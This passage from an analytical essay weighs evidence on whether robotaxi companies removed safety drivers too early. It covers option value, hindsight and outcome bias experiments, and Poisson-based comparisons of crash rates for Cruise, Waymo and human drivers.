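When a serious crash triggers the reversal, its timing can matter more than any of this. Bishop and colleagues point out that a system which exactly meets its target has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first tenth of the distance it should average between mishaps. A system ten times as dangerous has about a 63% chance over the same distance. If those were the only two possibilities, a crash that early would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, enough to raise the probability that the system is the more dangerous one from 30% to 74%.

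The observer should not multiply by 3 again for the company's decision to put its drivers back. The crash caused that reversal, so the 74% already reflects most of what the reversal could reveal. Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when each fact adds something that the others have not already made probable. A critic who treats a crash, a recall, a suspension and a reversal as four separate pieces of evidence against a removal may be counting one fault four times.

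### Does it help that the company can undo a removal?

Some people defend removing safety drivers on the ground that the decision can be reversed. This argument came up in August 2023, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. In *Resolution TL-19145*, on Cruise's application, the CPUC noted that it could modify, suspend or revoke its authorisations. Commissioner Darcie Houck, who voted in favour, said that after further incidents the commission could limit the number of vehicles or revoke the permits, according to the California Globe. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma called the vote premature. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the decision, quotes her as saying that the lack of an injury or death so far "isn't the end of the inquiry".

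The power to reverse was real. The DMV used its own version of it against Cruise less than three months later, but only after a Cruise car had dragged a woman along the street.

Economists have studied the general problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed developments that permanently damage the environment. They showed that people should make fewer irreversible decisions now if they expect to learn more later, a result that *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) calls the irreversibility effect. The OECD defines the related "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

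Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows where this value comes from. Let A and B be the later payoffs from two courses of action, both uncertain today. Someone who can wait and then choose expects E[max(A, B)], the average of the better payoff in each possible future, while someone who must choose now expects max(E[A], E[B]), the higher of the two average payoffs. The difference, which is never negative, is the option's value. Fisher stresses that the option is worth something only if information arrives and the decision maker is still free to act on it.

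By the same logic, acting early can make sense when the action is reversible. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the option to disinvest later raises a firm's incentive to invest. By analogy, a company that can put its drivers back may reasonably remove them on somewhat weaker evidence than one that cannot. Some reversals are then to be expected even under a sensible policy, and an industry with none might be waiting too long to remove drivers.

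*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) provides a simple model that can be adapted to Marlow, again with invented numbers. Removing the drivers brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years. There is a 40% chance that the cars are dangerous, and if they are, they also do damage of 3 a year. The expected value of the first year is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so Marlow should keep its drivers if only that year counts.

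But suppose the first driverless year reveals which kind of cars Marlow has. If they are safe, which has a 60% chance, Marlow gains another 1 in the second year. If they are dangerous, Marlow puts the drivers back and gets 0. The expected total over both years is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. If Marlow could not put the drivers back, the total would be −0.4, so removal is worthwhile only because Marlow can reverse it.

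The result depends on how much damage can occur in the first year. If the damage is 6 a year instead of 3, the expected total falls to −0.8, even though Marlow can still put every driver back. Reversing the permission prevents damage only in the second year and does not undo injuries from the first.

It also depends on whether Marlow has to remove the drivers in order to learn. If a year of testing with safety drivers would reveal the same information, Marlow could wait, learn and expect 0.6 instead of 0.4. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as testing has more than a 75% chance of exposing dangerous cars. Gans calls learning that does not require adoption "lab learning" and finds that it gives no extra reason to adopt early. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about risks over time and concludes that adoption should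 be gradual.

Supervised driving is probably good at exposing ordinary driving errors, because the safety driver takes over and the company records it. It is worse at showing what the car would have done next. A safety driver in the San Francisco car might have taken over before it acted on its faulty decision to pull over. This is an argument for learning from cars without safety drivers, but a weak one here, since a company can also test what happens after a collision in simulation or on a closed track.

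Removal also has to be reversible in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), drawing on work by Adner and Levinthal, sets three conditions for calling a staged decision a real option: a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. A company that has dismissed its safety drivers, or whose cars have no steering wheel, has no credible right to bring drivers back. If thousands of cars can all fail on the same evening, as happened on a smaller scale to Baidu's fleet in Wuhan, the downside is much larger than in a pilot with ten cars. If nobody has decided in advance what would bring the drivers back, managers under commercial pressure can always wait for more data.

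The argument then depends mostly on whether there are warning signs of a fault before it seriously hurts someone. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that companies will have to deploy under uncertainty. They argue that even 10 billion simulated miles and 10 million test miles would miss many dangerous situations that are individually rare but together fairly common. They think deployment is defensible if the expected risk is acceptable, the engineering is rigorous and the company investigates near misses instead of waiting for crashes. They reject the excuse that a company can accept a lower safety standard at first because updates will fix the bugs.

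The ratio of near misses to crashes therefore matters. If a fault produces 50 near misses for every serious crash, in random order, the chance that the crash comes first is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the company recognises only one near miss in ten, the chance that the crash comes before any recognised near miss is 1 in 6. Some faults give hardly any warning. A car's response to a person trapped underneath it matters only after a collision, so even millions of miles without one would barely test it. For a fault like that, bringing back safety drivers can protect later victims but not the first.

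Koopman has since been more critical of relying on a clean record. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases have the same problem. He would base expansion on the strength of the safety case instead. He disagrees here with Bishop and colleagues, who think cautious expansion can keep the risk within a chosen limit. But their method also requires good evidence of safety before the first mile. Neither view supports removing drivers simply because the company can bring them back.

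Early success may also mean less than it seemed to. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a model of learning about risky technologies, notes that later information can change the interpretation of earlier signals. If a fleet drives into a closed freeway lane, its clean record on streets with no roadworks becomes less reassuring, because driving there never tested for the fault.

### Questions to ask about a reversal

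- What set it off, and could the same thing have happened to a fleet with sound cars?
- Who demanded it, and what did they know about the driving system?
- How does this company usually respond to faults, and what did putting the drivers back cost it?
- Has the standard of acceptable risk changed since the removal?
- Was the fault in the first driverless release, or did it come with new software, new roads or a larger fleet?
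- Did the company have the hazard on file, and what did it do about it?
- Would a safety driver have prevented the failure?
- Did anything give warning before someone was hurt, and did the company act on it?

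## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

People who ask whether a fleet's trouble was foreseeable usually already know that it happened. Psychologists have studied the effect of this knowledge since the 1970s and distinguish two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. It leads critics to overestimate how visible a fault was before the company removed its safety drivers. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater knows exactly what odds the decision maker faced. A critic with this bias may judge the odds correctly and still think worse of the company because it was unlucky.

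### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as an 1814 war between British troops and Gurkhas in Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups did the same after one more sentence told them, usually falsely, which outcome had happened.

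In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the Gurkha story, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%.

The students also rated how much each fact mattered, including the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In another group that read the Gurkha story, students who believed the British had won rated that fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7, against 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. People reading a company's hazard log after an accident can make the same mistake. After Marlow's taxis drive into wet asphalt, an old entry about fallen cones looks like the most important line in the file, though it may have been one of several hundred when the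 managers read it.

Fischhoff found that asking students to set aside the outcome barely reduced its effect on their answers. The average effect was still 9.2 points when he told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 points when they guessed how others without that knowledge had answered. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had occurred. An engineer who remembers after a crash having always worried about the software may be sincere but wrong, so an email written before the crash is much better evidence.

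### Outcome bias

In Fischhoff's experiments, the students had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, stated the odds instead. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The man recovered in one version of the case and died in another.

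Twenty students rated 15 such medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The experimenters told them to judge the thinking behind each decision. The physician's decision to do the bypass scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, decisions scored an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when they succeeded.

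The same students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The effect size, or *d*, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10. When the patient made the decision himself, *d* was 0.77. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, it was 0.64.

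People rated the physician and the patient equally favorably after a success, but after a death they judged the physician more harshly than the patient who had taken the same risk for himself. This difference may matter for automated vehicles. A company that removes its safety drivers is closer to the physician, since passengers and pedestrians bear much of the risk.

Baron and Hershey also found that, in a set of gambles, students rated a choice more highly when they learned that the option not taken would have turned out badly. Similarly, a company that keeps its safety drivers may look wiser after a rival's driverless car hits someone, even though it has learned nothing about its own cars.

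### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

In the experiment closest to a dispute about removing safety drivers, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*) asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, when it was not in use. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge, the river could flood unless the operator raised the bridge. Like a safety driver, the operator would have nothing to do on most days.

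The students listened to about 30 minutes of testimony. One group heard it presented as a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. The others heard almost the same testimony presented as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a barge had lodged under the bridge and flooded a bakery.

Both versions used a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is worth taking if

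B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the harm. An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the city should hire one if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The mock jurors had instructions to estimate that chance from what the city knew when it decided.

In the planning meeting, 24% of the students would have hired the operator, but 58% of the mock jurors in the trial found the city liable for not hiring one.

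Some of this shift could be reasonable if the question were about the true risk. Two popular estimates of the annual chance of a flood were 5% and 15%. Someone who thinks these equally likely would put the chance at 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as probable if the higher figure is right, so after such a flood that person should be 75% confident in the higher figure and put the annual chance at 12.5%, which is enough to justify an operator. But the flood doesn't change what the city knew beforehand. Similarly, an early crash can be good evidence that a removal was premature in risk without showing that it was premature in process.

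The experiment has weaknesses. The setting may account for part of the difference, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, is about blame. The students also gave individual verdicts, while a real jury deliberates. But other researchers have found similar shifts, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, collects several of their results. The table gives the share of people who judged against the decision maker.

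| Decision | Outcome unknown | After learning of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A city does without a winter bridge operator | 24% | 58% |
| A railway keeps running trains on track declared hazardous | 33% | 67% |
| The same railway, with judges instead of mock jurors | 15% | 25% |
| A therapist treats a patient who may be dangerous | 9% | 24% |

The shift was largest in the close cases. Three-quarters of the people in the therapist study did not find the therapist negligent even when they knew the patient had become violent. Hindsight is therefore more likely to change the verdict on a removal that divided informed people at the time than on one that nearly all of them supported.

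Judges may do somewhat better than jurors. Their ten-point shift in the railway case was not statistically significant, and in a study of 900 American judges, knowing what a police search had found did not change their rulings on whether the police had good enough grounds to search. However, federal magistrate judges did overestimate how well they would have predicted the result of an appeal. These results give some hope that experienced regulators can resist the bias, but the studies did not test regulators.

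### How large and how reliable the effects are

Averaged over many studies, hindsight bias is fairly small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a similar average *d* of 0.39. At that size, about 65% of people who know an outcome will rate it as more foreseeable than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

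A small average effect can still change many decisions. *Hindsight Evidence* cites the 1991 analysis as estimating that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people who judge an unfamiliar matter after the event has happened. A dispute over a removal is probably unfamiliar to most of the public, since few of them have ever assessed a safety case.

FORRT's replication record *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original hindsight experiments. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding an average *d* of 0.60 with 890 people. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also repeated a related experiment from 1977, in which people judge how surprising a result would be, and found a *d* of 0.40 with 608 people.

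The more recent failure is *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a study of 431 Brazilians by Seda and colleagues, who published their plan of analysis in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, and the effect across all comparisons pooled was only *d* = 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, was also about depressive symptoms and may come from the same project, so the two should perhaps count as one.

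A 2010 experiment on outcome bias found that people rate the same conduct as less ethical when chance makes it end badly, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not find the effect in its main preregistered test. Aiyer and colleagues' result is much stronger, but it comes from a single medical story. Many studies have found both biases, so they are probably real, but their size in a dispute about robotaxis could be anywhere from negligible to large.

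### What reduces the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski warned some of their mock jurors about hindsight and told them to think of all the ways the events might have gone differently. This made almost no difference, and 56% of them still found the city liable. In earlier experiments they review, describing the bias to people, urging them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers did not help.

Considering other outcomes works better when people have to do it in writing. *Hindsight Evidence* describes a study in which mock jurors judged an auditor who had called a company stable six months before it failed. They were more favourable to the auditor if they first estimated the chances of two ways the company might have survived and then added a third of their own. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that the outcome was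 inevitable.

A warning from the defence lawyer can also reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. In another experiment, 29% of mock jurors who didn't know the outcome found a board negligent, compared with 57% of those who did. A third group also knew the outcome, but the defence lawyer warned them that the other side wanted them to second-guess the board. In that group 37% found the board negligent, so the warning removed about 70% of the effect. It is not clear why this worked so much better than the judge's instructions in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment.

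The surest method is to keep the outcome from the person who judges. In court this could mean splitting the trial, so that the jury decides about negligence before it hears about the damage, though jurors would guess that something had gone wrong. A company could more easily give the safety case and the hazard log, as they stood on the day of the removal, to engineers who don't know what happened next, and mix in files from launches that went well. If the engineers reject the file as often as people who know about the crash do, hindsight doesn't explain the criticism. This is harder for a famous case such as Cruise's, because any qualified engineer would recognise it.

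### When luck makes a decision look good

Outcome bias can also lead people to judge a bad decision too kindly. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations respond to near misses, tested this with a story about a manager who skips checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time is short. In one version the mission goes smoothly, in another a fault appears but the craft survives by luck, and in a third the same fault destroys it. People rated the manager whose craft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one who lost the craft, although all three had made the same choices.

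A driverless fleet produces many events like the second version. If one of Marlow's taxis enters the closed lane and stops a metre from a worker, the managers can treat it as a warning that the car doesn't recognise fallen cones, or as proof that the car stops for people. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that many would treat it as proof. Outsiders face the same temptation with Waymo's incidents without injury. An operator that has never reversed a removal may therefore get credit for being careful when it has only been lucky.

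A bad outcome may still affect judgments more than a good one. In the therapist study, 24% of those who learned that the patient had become violent found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those told nothing about the outcome and 6% of those who learned that the patient had not become violent. The good outcome therefore changed few verdicts, though the 9% baseline left little room for a decrease. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that was told nothing about the outcome, so their experiment cannot separate credit for success from blame for failure.

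### Blame for crashes

Experiments on automated vehicles have mostly not tested how knowing the outcome changes people's view of an earlier decision. Edmond Awad and colleagues, for example, had people divide the blame for a pedestrian's death between a human driver and an automated system that shared control of the car. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The pedestrian died in every version, so the experiment had no comparison with cases in which the pedestrian survived.

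Older experiments on ordinary driving come closer because they vary the outcome. Baron and Hershey describe one from 1966 in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse, and Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar result from 2008. But responsibility can mean how much punishment someone deserves, and there are reasons to punish people more for serious harm even if they reasoned no worse. A direct test would give people the same file on the removal of safety drivers, tell some of them about a later crash, and ask all of them whether the evidence at the time justified the removal.

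### When the outcome is fair evidence

A company accused of a premature removal may answer that its critics are judging in hindsight. The experiments only partly support this answer, because they compare group averages and cannot show that any particular critic is wrong. In the flood study, 24% of the planners wanted the operator before anything had happened. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two in five of the mock jurors who found the city liable would have wanted the operator even without knowing the outcome.

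Some critics also objected before the outcome was known. Commissioner Shiroma called the San Francisco expansion premature about two months before the Cruise crash, so hindsight cannot explain her view.

Outcomes are also more useful to people who know less than the decision maker did. Baron and Hershey told their students everything relevant that the physician knew, so the patient's death should not have affected the ratings. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide them. Outsiders who judge a safety-driver removal are usually in that position, because they see little of what the company knew.

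The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of harm. *Hindsight Evidence* measures how strongly an outcome counts as evidence with the same likelihood ratio that applies to a reversal, and gives surgery as an example. A patient may have a heart attack after an operation whether the care was good or bad, but a careful team almost never leaves a sponge inside a patient, so the sponge is stronger evidence of negligence even if it does less harm. In the Cruise crash, the collision is more like the heart attack and the dragging more like the sponge, though a single case can't show how often a careful company's cars would do the same.

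The essay treats a safety measure taken after an accident as a separate kind of evidence, because it is a response to an outcome and not an outcome itself. Putting safety drivers back after a crash is one such measure. It may mean that the company already knew the drivers were necessary, or only that the crash made it revise its estimate of the risk. US federal courts generally exclude such measures as proof of negligence, partly so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs.

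The hindsight objection is weakest when someone wrote the warning down before the outcome, as some Cruise employees did. A dated document shows that the company could have known of the danger, which is the point on which memory is least reliable, but not how seriously the company should have taken it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, both the planners and the jurors saw a memorandum from the city's own disaster commission that warned of a flood, car accidents and boat collisions, and recommended considering a winter operator. Three-quarters of the planners still thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Ignoring a warning that puts the risk above the company's own limit is much harder to excuse, because a reader can see that the company should have waited without knowing about the crash.

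## What crash statistics can show with so few events

Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet may have one or none in its whole history, and a count that low is consistent with a very wide range of true risks. Crash statistics still seem a fairer way to judge a safety-driver removal than anyone's opinion, because hindsight doesn't change how many crashes occurred. But it can influence which crashes people choose to count.

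### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet has an average of λ serious crashes per mile and drives n miles, the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Here λn is the expected number of crashes, e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The probability of no crashes is therefore e^(−λn).

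Suppose Marlow's taxis drive 2 million miles without a serious crash. If their true rate is one per million miles, we would expect 2 crashes, and the chance of having none is e^(−2), or about 14%, so that rate is still quite possible. At 1.5 per million miles, we would expect 3, and the chance of having none falls to 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so they would say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.5 per million miles.

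After n miles with no events, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n per mile, because e^(−3) is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Aurora's trucks drove about 6,000 driverless miles before the observer moved to the driver's seat. If they had no serious crash in that time, we can conclude only that their serious crash rate was probably below one per 2,000 miles. A rate near that limit would be terrible for any driver, so those miles are almost useless as evidence about the trucks' safety.

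The model's assumptions often fail for automated fleets. New software can change the rate overnight, and one fault can stop many cars together, as happened in Wuhan. Counting the Wuhan stoppages as 100 independent events would make the estimated rate seem much more certain than it is.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

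Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. A fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than theirs would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about five centuries. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode.

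Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes fewer miles when the events counted are common. A fleet could show that it matches the reported human rates with 3.9 million miles free of injuries or 1.6 million free of crashes. Peter Bishop therefore suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), he pointed out that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes works if automated cars have roughly the same mix of minor and severe crashes as people do. The Cruise dragging is a reason to doubt that they do, because few human drivers would have made that mistake and it could not be predicted from a count of minor crashes.

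The 275 million miles now look achievable, since Waymo had driven 271.3 million without a human driver by June 2026. But Waymo drove those miles after it removed its drivers, so they could not have informed that decision in 2017. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

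### One injured pedestrian in 5 million miles

The October 2023 crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving, according to Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The simplest estimate of the injury rate is therefore one per 5 million miles. The Poisson model gives a 95% interval from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, so the highest plausible rate is about 220 times the lowest.

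That calculation assumes the 5 million miles was fixed in advance, but people quoted that figure because of the crash. If the count instead stops at the first injury, the interval narrows slightly, to between one injury per 1.4 million miles and one per 200 million.

The choice of which events to count makes more difference. Before the woman was injured in October, Cruise had already reported an injury in its first million driverless miles, when one of its cars turned left and collided with a speeding driver. NHTSA also investigated the October crash together with three other pedestrian-related events. Counting all four over the same 5 million miles would give an interval from one event per 0.5 million miles to one per 4.6 million. This rate is much higher because it covers a milder kind of event, and an honest account of the fleet could include both figures.

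### How often the fault would recur

Cruise instead estimated how often the particular fault would cause harm. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA a month after the crash, describes about three weeks of searching past driving data and simulating similar collisions. Cruise concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

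The recall covered driverless software going back to 26 October 2021, so the fault was present for nearly all of Cruise's driverless operation. It is therefore relevant to whether the original removal of safety drivers was premature, and the 5 million miles are a reasonable measure of the fleet's exposure to the fault.

At one event per 10 million miles, one end of Cruise's range, the expected number in 5 million miles is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, so the crash would be fairly unsurprising. At one per 100 million miles, the other end of the range, the chance is about 5%.

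Cruise produced the range after the crash and may already have taken the crash into account. If so, treating the crash as evidence for the higher rate, at which it is about eight times as probable, would count it twice. Cruise's filing contains no calculation that would settle this, and the company had an interest in a low figure. For scale, Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. Cruise estimated that this one fault would cause 1 to 10 collisions with a risk of serious injury over the same distance.

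### Choosing the event after seeing it

Almost any accident looks improbable if it is described in enough detail, so the 5% figure doesn't show that Cruise was unlucky. Nobody had asked in advance about this exact combination of a thrown pedestrian, a misclassified collision and a map error. If a Cruise car had instead driven into an open trench, people would have calculated the chance of that afterward, and it would also have been small. A decision to remove safety drivers depends on the chance of any accident that serious.

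A fleet's chance of a serious accident can be high even when each hazard is rare. Suppose a fleet has 20 separate hazards, each of which causes a serious accident once per 100 million miles on average. Together they cause one per 5 million miles, so the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is 63%. Whichever hazard causes the first accident will look like a fluke, because it had only about a 1-in-20 chance of causing one in that distance. If engineers then eliminate that hazard, they reduce the total risk by only a twentieth.

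Nobody knows how many such hazards Cruise's cars had, but the dragging was not the first that the company considered rare. Cruise called the left-turn crash a "one-time event", changed the software and issued a recall. Later a Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 miles per hour. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible link, and the car had predicted the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* described the fault as "exceptionally rare" because the company had found no similar collision in over a million driverless miles. Cruise updated the fleet within two days.

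Cruise may have been right about each of these faults. But we would expect to see three different rare faults in about two years if the fleet had many of them, and repairing each one as it appears gives little reassurance about the others.

A company can avoid much of this problem by choosing which crashes to count before it removes safety drivers. Marlow might decide to count every crash that sends someone to hospital, whatever the cause, and write down how many it would tolerate in the first 5 million miles. Nobody could then make the record look better or worse by changing which crashes count afterwards.

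### Comparisons of Cruise's overall crash rate

Minor crashes happen often enough to give better statistics. Three analyses compared Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers and reached different conclusions about whether Cruise was safer, mostly because they counted human crashes differently.

Cruise's own analysis was the most favourable. Its cars had 36 collisions in their first million driverless miles. Cruise initially claimed that they had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, 92% fewer as the main contributor and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* raised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74% after the company's research partners refined the human benchmark.

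Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports a human benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles. A fleet with 65% fewer would have about 23, not 36. The figures differ because Cruise's comparison included only collisions that it thought a human driver would have reported. This adjustment is sensible in principle, since Cruise's sensors could detect the lightest touch, but it removed about a third of Cruise's collisions.

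The crash rate for human drivers also involved a good deal of estimation. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and a Virginia Tech institute recorded ride-hail driving with instruments in the cars. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data were unsuitable because they cover only police-reported crashes and are not specific to dense cities. The Michigan fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles and the Virginia Tech fleet had 50.5. A statistical model developed by Cruise was then used to estimate how many crashes each method had missed, which gave a rate of 64.9 per million miles.

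A corrected rate can legitimately be higher than both raw rates, since each method may miss crashes the other catches. But Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suspected that the model counted some crashes twice when the records from the two methods did not match exactly. Cruise's 23 collisions would be only a little over a third fewer than expected at the raw Michigan rate.

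The injury comparison is based on even fewer events. Cruise's human benchmark was 11.76 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so 74% fewer implies about three such crashes for Cruise. With three events, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 25% to 95%, even if the human rate is exactly right. The main-contributor figure depends on roughly two Cruise collisions and on an assumption that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their own collisions.

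Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, reached the opposite result with funding from the DMV. For comparison, they used the 2,158 crashes that Uber reported over 139 million miles in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles under their unpaid pilot permit and 63.9 under their paid one.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Cruise's crash rate and Uber's. Cruise had 44 crashes in 0.73 million miles, compared with about 11 expected at Uber's rate, and the 95% interval for Cruise's rate is 44 to 81 per million miles. Reporting rules explain at least part of the gap, because driverless companies had to report every crash to NHTSA, while Uber drivers may not have told their company about every minor one. But Waymo's driverless cars reported under the same rule in the same city and had 14.1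 crashes per million miles, so the rule cannot explain why Cruise's rate was four times as high as Waymo's.

Chen and Shladover's mileage for Cruise may be too low, which would inflate its crash rate. They counted 0.73 million miles up to August 2023, but Cruise had reported a million by that February, nearly all in San Francisco, and expected to double that by the middle of the year. If the 44 crashes happened over 2 million miles, the rate would be 22 per million. The crash count may also be too low, since Cruise itself listed 36 in its first million miles. Even that figure, without any adjustment, is more than twice Uber's rate.

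The third analysis, by the engineer and former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings, covers December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives its crash rates per 100 million miles: as high as 3,000 for Cruise, nearly 1,400 for ride-hail drivers, and 224 for average drivers on roads other than interstates. Cummings considered comparing crash rates scientifically invalid and went on to study causes. In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes, another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind, often after the driverless car had braked for something that was not there. A company that counts only crashes in which it was the "primary contributor" could easily leave out these rear-end crashes.

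| Analysis | Cruise crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Source of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | About 23, or 36 without adjustment | 64.9 | San Francisco ride-hail cars with instruments, plus a correction for missed crashes |
| Chen and Shladover | 58.6 and 63.9 | 15.5 | Crashes Uber reported in San Francisco in 2020 |
| Cummings, in Land Line | Up to 30 | Nearly 14 for ride-hail, 2.2 for average drivers | Ride-hail drivers; average drivers on non-interstate roads |

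The human rates differ by a factor of nearly 30, far more than the Cruise rates do, so a rate of 30 crashes per million miles would look very good against the first benchmark but very bad against the last. The human rates vary partly because people often don't report small crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimate that about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, including a third of those with injuries.

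IIHS kept only the automated-vehicle crashes that someone would probably have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, including 50 that involved Cruise. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, gives no crash rate for Cruise because mileage was available only for Waymo.

Cruise's claim to have outperformed human drivers "by a large margin" was therefore stronger than its data allowed. The opposite claim, that its cars were several times worse, is also uncertain, though the comparison with Waymo does count against them. For a decision about safety drivers, supervised cars may be a better comparison than Uber. Chen and Shladover found 15.7 crashes per million miles for automated cars with safety drivers in San Francisco, about a quarter of the driverless Cruise rate. This would be strong evidence that removing the drivers increased crashes if the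 supervised figure came from Cruise alone, but it also includes Waymo, Zoox and Lyft.

Even a perfect comparison of minor crashes would not have revealed the fault behind the dragging. Cruise's estimate of the fault's frequency implies only a 1% to 10% chance that it would have appeared in the first million driverless miles.

### What road testing can support at the moment of removal

When a company is about to remove its safety drivers, it has no driverless crashes to count. Its record from supervised driving reflects the car and the driver together, and as Chen and Shladover note, a crash the driver prevents never produces a report. Developers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the count of simulated crashes then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

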